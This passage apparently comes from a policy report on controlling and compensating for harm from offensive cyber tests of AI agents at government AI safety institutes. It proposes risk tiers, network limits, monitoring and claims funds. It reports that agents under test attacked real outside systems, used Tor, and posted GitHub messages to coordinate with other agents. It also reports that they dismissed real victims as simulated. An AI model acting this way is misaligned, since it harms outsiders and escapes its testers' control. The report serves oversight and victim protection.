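Testers will object that they have no time to wait for approval. Irregular, which tests models for leading AI developers, reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours for thousands of simulations. A monthly approval committee would make such work impossible. The approving official could instead give standing approval to types of low-risk test, and a deputy could decide on riskier tests within a day.

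### Risk tiers and internet access

The simplest way to sort tests by risk is by what the agent can connect to. An engineer can check those connections before the test starts, whereas nobody at AISI predicted how Mythos 5 would behave.

| Tier | What the agent can reach | Who approves the test | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Only the cyber range | Named official, through a standing approval | Automatic monitoring |
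| Medium | The cyber range and a short list of sites for downloading tools | Named official, for each test | Automatic monitoring, with staff on call |
| High | The open internet, or systems that other people use | Named official and someone outside the institute | A person watching every run |

Turning off a model's cyber filters should not by itself put a test in the high tier, because most offensive AI tests require it. Testers would probably want GitHub on the medium tier's list because it hosts so many tools, but the agent attacked the two developers there. The connection should let an agent download files but not open accounts or post anything. Keeping a copy of the tools on the institute's own servers would be safer still.

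*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a more detailed scheme. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, with support from Google, and drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. In a matrix, they list six kinds of access that an outside evaluator might have to a model and rate the severity of risks such as model theft and accidental exposure. They then assign technical, procedural and contractual controls to the developer, the evaluator or both.

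Hurel and colleagues' scheme mainly protects a developer's model from evaluators and thieves, but foreign parties need protection from the model. It covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government regulators. A drafter could keep its format but replace the kinds of access to a model with the outside systems an agent might reach.

The institutes' own joint guidance offers less on this point. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which the ten-member international network of institutes completed in July, recommends disabling internet access where it is not essential, because models may spoil the results by looking up answers. It also recommends recording whether a model's safeguards were on or off and justifying the choice. It excludes red-team testing and tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices suit agents too,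 and it does not cover notifying or compensating victims. According to AISI, the network plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance, so the institutes could add these subjects then.

A stronger objection to restricting internet access is that it makes tests less realistic. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet, and a score from a sealed network could understate what a criminal could do with the same model. But an institute can recover much of the realism with local copies of tools and simulated websites. AISI's researchers simulated the internet in their October experiments. Testers who still want open access should have to write down which measurement would fail without it. They could then do a few closely watched runs instead of 122 runs without live monitoring.

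### Written limits and checks before the test

In July, AISI gave its agents a list of systems that were off limits. A safer list would name the systems an agent may attack and forbid everything else. It should also forbid certain methods. TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for threat-led tests, rules out destroying equipment, changing data in an uncontrolled way, and blackmailing, threatening or bribing employees. For AI agents, the list should add contacting strangers, opening accounts under false names and leaving messages for other agents. According to AISI, one of the July agents posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

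The agents should receive these limits in their prompts, but the institute cannot rely on them to follow the limits, since Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even when it could state that doing so would harm real people. If something went wrong, a court or an investigator could still use the document to see exactly what the institute had authorised.

Testers can easily catch some mistakes before a test begins. NAAIMES recommends starting with small runs to check that everything works, and such a run might have exposed the wrong prompt in July. Testers should also check that fictional targets do not share a name with anyone real. Irregular normally checks the background of invented company names, but one of its names matched a little-known real domain, and several models attacked it. The company now recommends repeating the check before every run because people constantly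 register new domains. Testers could avoid the problem by using address endings such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that they never lead to a real site. However, an agent might then realise that the target was fictional.

### Terms with contractors and developers

The institute should answer to victims for the whole test and recover money from its contractors or the model's developer afterwards. Otherwise each organisation could tell the victim to claim from one of the others.

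Article 27 of DORA contains useful terms for contractors. Testers must have relevant expertise, and either hold an accreditation or follow a formal code of conduct. They must also provide an independent audit of how they manage the risks of testing, and carry professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. The audit must cover redress for the financial firm's business risks, but the article has no provision on redress for outsiders. An institute's contract should require insurance that also covers outsiders.

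The contract should also include a test description that both sides have checked. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Irregular plans to work with its customers on a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and assumptions. If both sides sign such a document, a victim's lawyer can see who was responsible for the connection.

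Terms are harder to impose on developers. AISI depends on their goodwill for access to models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, so a company unwilling to accept liability could withhold its model. AISI would be more likely to get developers to promise to share warnings, for example by telling the institute within a day if the same model has attacked real systems elsewhere. Developers have their own reasons to want clear terms. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing, including requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. Both sides could reasonably agree that either may stop a test at any time.

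### Monitoring, logs and the power to stop

Live monitoring is difficult because agents in these tests are supposed to behave like attackers. Irregular says existing tools flag most of a model's legitimate actions as suspicious. The real incidents the company found occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

Monitoring where an agent connects is easier than judging what it is doing. If an agent tries to reach an address not on the approved list, the system should block the connection and pause the run. This would have caught the agent's use of Tor in July. It would not detect an attack through an approved site, which is another reason to limit agents to downloading from those sites.

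Someone also has to act on the alerts. Alderson's *ai safety vs security* quotes OpenAI's report on the attack on Hugging Face, which says a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June, about two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using an internal system as a message board, but the attack still went ahead. Alderson also quotes Anthropic's admission that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.

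The rules should therefore state who must respond to an alert and how quickly. A security officer on duty should be able to stop every run without asking the research team. TIBER-EU gives a similar power to the control team, the few people inside the financial firm who know about the test. The officer should ignore any agent reasoning that describes the target as simulated, because Mythos 5's reasoning described real people that way. Stopping a test by mistake wastes a few hours of computing, which is much less serious than damaging a stranger's computer.

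NAAIMES recommends keeping full logs of a model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its environment, along with its version and settings. Researchers need these records to reproduce a result, and a victim would need them to prove a claim. The institute should also keep its network logs, alerts and approval records. It should store a copy of everything where the testing team cannot alter it for at least six years, the usual time limit for a negligence claim in England. Some logs will contain personal data or instructions for attacks, but the institute can restrict who may read them.

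### What AISI had changed by October 2026

Before resuming most of its testing at the start of October, AISI tightened its controls on internet access, reassessed how it designs tests and introduced monitoring meant to flag or block forbidden actions as they happen. Testers now have to justify internet access, and later that month Anthropic confirmed that such access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI had also promised extra checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

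These changes address most of the causes AISI identified in August. AISI called the work a first phase, and some tests were apparently still on hold.

All three changes are meant to prevent another incident. AISI does not appear to have set a deadline for notifying victims, opened a contact point for claims or arranged a way to pay compensation. METR's outside review was still to come. If the losses in the working example had happened in November, the firm and the freelancer would have had the same legal options as in July.

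### Notifying victims and foreign authorities

The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity sets deadlines for reporting incidents that an institute could adopt. It requires organisations in important sectors to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

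Within 24 hours of confirming that an agent has affected an outside system, an institute should warn the platform involved, every victim it can identify and the national cyber response team in each country it knows to be affected. It often won't be able to identify every victim. In the working example, AISI could not have listed everyone who had installed the harmful update, but it could have published the update's name and version number. Some people might then have removed it before losing anything.

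The main recent international commitment, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is much looser. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States did not sign, so the commitment would not apply to a test by the American centre at NIST. An alert shared among governments and companies might also never reach a freelancer.

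An early warning needs to include only what the agent affected, when it did so and what signs to look for, so it should not reveal the secret techniques that officials may want to protect. AISI reported that the Canadian institute has proposed a similar compromise for test results, under which evaluators would be open about their purpose and methods but withhold details that would help attackers. If announcing a weakness would expose other people to attack, the institute could delay the public notice for a few days while warning known victims privately.

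Victims also need a single contact point whose address stays the same when ministers reorganise departments. It should acknowledge each message within two working days, pass it to whoever can deal with it, and accept urgent reports from people who think an agent is attacking them. Demir could not have known that the agent he was arguing with belonged to the British government. If an institute blocked Tor and published the internet addresses its tests use, as NICT does, a stranger could check whether suspicious traffic came from a test.

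### Evidence and outside investigation

Once an institute declares an incident, it should suspend all routine deletion of records. It should also save a copy of anything its agents have left on a public site before asking the site to remove it. Irregular recommends that organisations agree in advance how to share evidence such as model transcripts. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes a planned programme for sharing AI incidents that includes notification deadlines, compulsory preservation of evidence and a procedure for reviewing what happened. The programme is a useful template, but its requirements apply only to its members, so a government would still have to make them binding on its own institute.

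Voluntary investigation leaves too much to the organisation being investigated. AISI, for example, chose its own reviewers and negotiated the review's scope with them. Mackenzie Arnold, managing director of US law and policy at the Institute for Law & AI, said that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient" and called for compulsory reporting and the ability to investigate serious incidents (LawAI, 2026). The same argument applies to public institutes, because although AISI has been fairly open about its mistakes, the next institute might be less open.

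Aviation has a better model in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. The country where a crash happens normally opens an investigation, sends a preliminary report within 30 days and tries to publish a final one within a year. A country whose citizens died can appoint an expert to follow the investigation. If AI tests had similar rules, Germany and the United States could each send an expert to London after an incident like the one in the working example.

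Air accident investigators try to prevent future crashes and do not assign blame, which encourages witnesses to talk. Victims of an AI test would still need facts to support a claim, so the investigator could keep interviews confidential but publish a full account of events, including the precautions the institute considered and rejected. Courts could also order the institute to disclose its original logs and approval records. The published account should leave out working attack code and the names of victims who want privacy.

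### Ways of paying victims

The least expensive reform for Britain would be to promise not to claim sovereign immunity when a foreign party sues over an AISI test. This would let the Texas firm sue in Texas, and the freelancer would not have to persuade a German court that the test was a private act. But both would still have to prove negligence, and the freelancer would have to risk a large part of €40,000 on lawyers. The promise would also need to cover the seizure of Britain's property, or Britain would need to make a separate promise to pay any final judgment.

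A claims office would help the freelancer more. The United States has had a similar system for its armed forces since 1942. Under the Foreign Claims Act, military commissions can pay people abroad up to $100,000 for damage from non-combat activities such as training exercises, often without proof that anyone was careless. NATO members have a more convenient arrangement for visiting forces. If an American soldier on duty damages a German's property in Germany, the owner files a claim with the German authorities, who handle it much as if their own army had caused the damage. When the United States alone is responsible, it normally reimburses 75 per cent of the payment, and Germany bears the rest.

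An agreement like NATO's would let the freelancer deal with a German office in German, without facing British immunity. It would also give the German government a reason to examine the claim carefully, because it would pay part of the compensation. But Germany might object to paying a quarter of the cost of a British mistake, so Britain may have to offer to pay everything.

A claims office would still need a rule on what victims must prove. If it paid only for negligence, it would have to investigate AISI's decisions in every case, which could take months. Under a no-fault rule, a victim would have to show only that the agent caused the loss. This seems fairer because AISI chose to run the test and the victim could do very little to avoid the harm. A no-fault rule would also cover destroyed files and lost income that English negligence law might exclude.

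The main objection to no-fault payment is that it invites opportunistic claims. Anyone whose computer failed in late July could blame AISI. But the institute's logs would show what its agents released and when, and claimants would have to produce traces of the same code and proof of their loss. If the institute failed to keep its logs, the office should accept any plausible claim. Capping payments to each victim would make fraud less attractive. Larger claims could go to court, which would deduct whatever the victim had already received.

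Insurance is more useful for contractors than for governments. The British government normally bears its own risks because it can spread losses more cheaply than an insurer. An insurer would also struggle to set a price because very few incidents have happened, and it might exclude attacks by autonomous agents. Victims may have their own cyber insurance. The rules should state whether those insurers can recover their payouts from the institute, because allowing this could greatly increase the cost of the scheme.

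A fund shared by several institutes would be most useful after a joint test. Victims could claim without first finding out whose agent caused the damage, and the institutes could settle their shares later. The international funds for oil spills work similarly, collecting contributions from companies that receive oil by sea. A careless institute could leave the others to pay, so the fund should recover most of each payment from the institute that ran the test and charge higher contributions to institutes that run riskier tests.

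### What a shared fund might cost

Nobody has published reliable figures for all the institutes' tests, so the following calculation is illustrative. It assumes that the network's ten members each run 20 offensive AI tests a year, with 100 runs per test.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Tests per year | 10 institutes × 20 tests | 200 |
| Runs per year | 200 tests × 100 runs | 20,000 |
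| Runs that reach an outsider | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| Runs that cause a loss | 1 in 10 of those | 0.2, or one every five years |
| Expected payments per year | 0.2 × average loss of $2 million | $400,000 |
| Yearly budget | Payments plus $600,000 to run the fund | $1 million |
| Reserve | Five average losses, paid in at the start | $10 million |

If all ten institutes contributed equally, each would pay $1 million at the start and $100,000 a year. But contributions should depend on how many tests an institute runs and how risky those tests are. The average loss of $2 million equals the combined losses of eight businesses like the Texas firm.

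The 1 in 10,000 figure is the upper limit that Irregular reported for its advanced simulations, and it may be too high for well-contained tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) suggests a lower rate, with three incidents in the first 141,000 or so transcripts, or about 1 in 47,000. A much wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious as the four known incidents, though many of those transcripts did not come from cyber tests. The assumption that one incident in ten causes a loss is rougher. AISI found no real-world harm from its ten runs with unsanctioned actions. In Anthropic's four incidents, models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and the owners may have had to spend money investigating and securing them.

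With these assumptions, the chance of two or more harmful tests in the same year is less than 2 per cent. The reserve could cover five average losses, but a single large loss is a greater threat. If a harmful update reached 10,000 firms like the one in Texas, losses would total $2.5 billion, 250 times the reserve. The fund would need a limit on payouts for each test, perhaps $10 million, and governments would have to negotiate over anything above it.

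The result depends most on how well the institutes contain their agents. In AISI's July test, 10 of the 122 runs included unsanctioned actions. At that rate, 20,000 runs would produce about 1,640 such runs a year, and expected payments would rise from $400,000 to roughly $330 million. That projection is too pessimistic, because many of the July actions came from one connected effort and some were minor. Even so, network controls would save far more money than careful design of the fund.

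### A minimum version and a stronger one

British ministers could introduce the minimum version in the table below by publishing new terms of reference for AISI and getting the Treasury to approve the payments. The stronger version would need an Act of Parliament and agreements with other governments.

| Choice | Minimum version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Named official outside the testing team | Outside approver as well for high-tier tests |
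| Internet access | Written justification and a list of approved sites | Open access only with a person watching every run |
| Stopping a test | Security officer can stop all runs | Automatic pause as well, and developers can also stop a test |
| Notice | 24 hours for known victims, platforms and foreign response teams | The same deadline in law, with a report to Parliament on any breach |
| Investigation | Outside reviewer, with the scope made public | Investigator with legal power to obtain records, and experts from victims' countries |
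| Compensation | Claims office that pays proven losses up to £50,000 without proof of fault | No-fault payments up to $500,000 per victim from a shared fund, and a waiver of immunity for larger claims |

The minimum version would cover the freelancer's whole loss but only part of the Texas firm's, and the firm would have to sue for the rest or accept a smaller settlement. Ministers should also agree not to use a missed court deadline as a defence if it passes while the claims office is considering a case, since Texas law gives the firm only two years to sue. Under the stronger version, both victims could recover everything without going to court.

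The minimum version would cost little. Its main expense would be a small office that might go years without a valid claim, and an existing Cabinet Office team could do the work. It would mostly delay tests with open internet access, which AISI says it no longer treats as the default. The stronger version is harder to justify for one institute acting alone, because $10 million is a lot to hold in reserve against one harmful test every few decades.

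AISI could start by proposing common rules to the other institutes. It said in October that it was trying to develop best practice for AI companies that could later inform formal standards, and companies may take its advice more seriously if it follows similar rules itself. The American centre's participation would matter most to British victims, because Congress has barred claims against the US government for injuries abroad. Unless the US joined the fund or changed that law, the British firm in the reversed example would gain nothing from Britain's reforms.
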